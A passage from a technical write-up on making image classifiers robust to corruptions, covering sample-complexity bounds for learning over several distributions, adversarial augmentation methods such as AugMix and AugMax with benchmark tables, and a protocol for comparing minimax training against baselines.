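| 1 | 1,000 from each of the 100 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 from each of the 100, then 1,000 from the one still unsolved | 11,000 |
| 3 | 10 from each of the 100, then 100 from each of the 11 still unsolved, then 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

Haghtalab and colleagues show that when a perfect classifier exists, learning in r rounds takes on the order of (k^(2/r) × d + k)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that a factor of about k^(1/r) is unavoidable. In the general case, about √k rounds are enough to reduce the number of examples to about (d + k)/ε². The best earlier method needed on the order of ln k/ε² rounds. For k = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1,800 rounds, compared with ten for the newer method. Both figures leave out constants, and the figure of ten also leaves out logarithmic factors.

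Noisy labels make several distributions more expensive than this suggests. Hanashiro and colleagues assume that one classifier is best on every distribution and that each label disagrees with it with some probability below one half. With a fixed noise rate, a single distribution still needs only about d/ε examples. For k distributions, the requirement is on the order of

d/ε + k × min{1/ε², d/ε}

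With d = 1,000, k = 15 and ε = 0.01, that is 250,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 without noise. The extra examples are needed to check the classifier. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes about 10,000 examples per distribution, however good the classifier is. Blur that makes some digits ambiguous has a similar effect to noisy labels.

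The data requirement rises again if the goal is to come within ε of each distribution's own lowest error rate and those rates are unknown. This goal corresponds to minimising the largest excess loss. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that not knowing the rates adds at least on the order of k√d/ε examples to the requirement, or about 47,000 here.

These totals, like the bounds for the per-example worst case, are far too large to use as targets for a neural network. They are more useful for comparing ways of collecting data.

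### Corruptions missing from the list

The guarantee is useful for an unlisted corruption only if its images have a similar distribution to those of the listed ones. Let t be the total variation distance between the unlisted corruption's images and some mixture of the listed corruptions' images, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. The error rate on the unlisted corruption is at most the worst listed error rate plus t. But t is close to 1 even for two kinds of noise that look alike to a person, because their exact pixel values distinguish them. The bound is then too loose to be useful, which is consistent with the poor transfer between types of noise that Geirhos and colleagues found.

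A common response is to train on a wide range of random changes. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, passes each image through three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours. It mixes the three results with random weights and blends the mixture with the original image. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and altered versions. AugMix excludes operations that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a test on that benchmark measures performance on unlisted corruptions.

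*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) added an adversary to this procedure. It still draws the operations at random, but it chooses the mixing weights by taking five or ten gradient steps that raise the network's loss. It also changes how the network normalises its internal signals, because the harder images vary more. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruptions of each benchmark. The networks are a 29-layer ResNeXt for the CIFAR data and an 18-layer residual network for ImageNet.

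| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7 | 47.8 | 30.9 |
| AugMix | 89.1 | 65.4 | 34.6 |
| AugMax with new normalisation | 92.1 | 68.9 | 35.0 |

Random augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. The adversarial version adds about three points on the CIFAR benchmarks and 0.4 points on ImageNet-C, where a pass through the data took 45% longer than with AugMix.

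The new normalisation also accounts for some of the improvement. With a third network and three random seeds, AugMix scored 89.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and AugMax with the new normalisation scored 90.7%. Giving AugMix the same normalisation raised its score to 89.7%, so the adversary contributed about 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100-C, it contributed 1.3 points.

More adversarial search can make the result much worse. Wang and colleagues tested several combinations with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100.

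| What the adversary chooses | Clean images | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation beyond the standard kind | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| Mixing weights (AugMax) | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| Settings of the operations, such as the angle | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Both | 56.6 | 38.7 |

A network trained against an adversary that controls both the settings and the mixing weights performs worse than one given standard training, even on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the fully adversarial images, which are hard but too similar to each other. AugMax keeps its images varied by choosing the operations at random.

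Training with an adversary helped more when the test was also adversarial. When the test used the most harmful of ten random rotations and shifts for each CIFAR-10 image, accuracy was 30.3% with standard training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. Wang and colleagues report only averages for the corruption benchmarks, so we don't know how much AugMax improved accuracy on the worst corruption.

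*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) searches a wider space of changes. The method starts with a network that turns one image into another, for example by compressing and reconstructing it. Small changes to this network's weights distort its output in many ways, such as shifting colours or blurring details. For each training image, the method takes gradient steps on these weights to raise the classifier's loss. It limits the change to each layer's weights to a small fraction of their size, and it scales back distortions that make the image too different from the original.

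An earlier method, DeepAugment, distorts such networks at random, using hand-written rules. On CIFAR-10-C, the mean error rate was 10.90% for AugMix, 8.11% for DeepAugment and 7.83% for the adversarial method combined with both. The improvement from 8.11% to 7.83% is small, and it could be due to combining the methods just as easily as to the adversary. A method that searched for harmful pixel changes instead had an error rate of 23.51%, so which changes the adversary can search matters more than having an adversary.

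In their theory, Calian and colleagues assume that the training distortions cover every corruption that can occur in use, that none of them changes the label, and that at least one available classifier is always right. Under these assumptions, and with enough data, idealised versions of both random and adversarial training reach zero error on the corruptions that occur in use. Neither method has this guarantee if the training distortions miss a corruption, so they measured how well two of their image networks could imitate the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

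In *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from images to sets, such as the points in a three-dimensional scan, which may lose points or gain false ones in use. Their method converts each set into a list of numbers, mixes it with those of similar sets, and chooses the mixing weights that raise the loss most. Like AugMax, it lets the adversary choose only the weights on a few plausible alternatives. They report better results than earlier set encoders on four tasks, with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

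Adding random augmentation such as AugMix to a corruption family takes less computation than adding an adversary that chooses the mixing weights. The program can apply AugMix before or after each listed corruption, or include it in the family as one more entry. The adversary is worth trying next if there is enough computing time.

### A test protocol

The trainer should split the clean images into training, validation and test sets before applying any corruption. Otherwise a blurred copy of a digit image may be in the test set while a tilted copy of the same image is in the training set, and the test would no longer measure performance on new images. If the trainer uses held-out losses to update the corruption weights, those losses should come from a separate part of the validation images.

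The comparison needs at least three methods:

1. The equal mixture, with its own tuning and enough training steps.
2. Fixed unequal weights, chosen on the validation images. For two or three corruptions, the trainer can try a grid. For more, the candidates can be the final weights from the minimax run and a dozen or so random sets.
3. Minimax training, with the repairs that the family needs.

All three should have the same computing budget, counted in forward and backward passes and including tuning runs. Each needs its own search over regularisation and stopping time, since the Waterbirds results show how much a shared setting can favour one method. If the minimax result is an ensemble of 50 networks, each baseline should also be an ensemble of 50.

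For every method, the trainer should select settings and stopping time by the error on the worst corruption in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The validation set also has to be large enough. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, most minority groups had two validation images each, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some of the networks they selected did much worse on new images than networks they had rejected. When a program generates the corruptions, each corruption can have as many validation images as there are clean ones.

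The results should include the error on the worst corruption, the mean error and the error on clean images, preferably with the full table of corruptions. The measured worst error tends to be too high because it is the largest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a network has a true error rate of 2% on each of 15 corruptions, and the trainer measures each on 1,000 separate images. The largest measured rate will be about 2.8% on average. A network with a true rate of 2.5% on one corruption and 1.5% on the other 14 will have a largest measured rate of about 2.6% on average, so it will tend to look better even though its true worst error is higher.

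This bias works against minimax training because it tends to equalise the errors. More test images reduce the bias. The trainer can also identify each network's worst corruption on the validation images and then report the test error on that corruption.

Each method should run with at least five random seeds, and the report should give the spread as well as the mean. The small gap between single networks on MNIST shows why one run of each method isn't enough.

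The trainer should keep some corruptions out of both training and tuning. Leaving out a whole family, such as all the noises, is better than leaving out a single type, because a network may do well on one kind of noise only through training on a similar one. Repeating the experiment with a different family left out shows how much the result depends on that choice. For large pretrained models, some of the held-out corruptions should be artificial ones like those in LAION-C. The trainer should also compare the results with those of a network trained only on clean images, because training on one kind of damage can make a network worse at handling another, as noise training did for fog.
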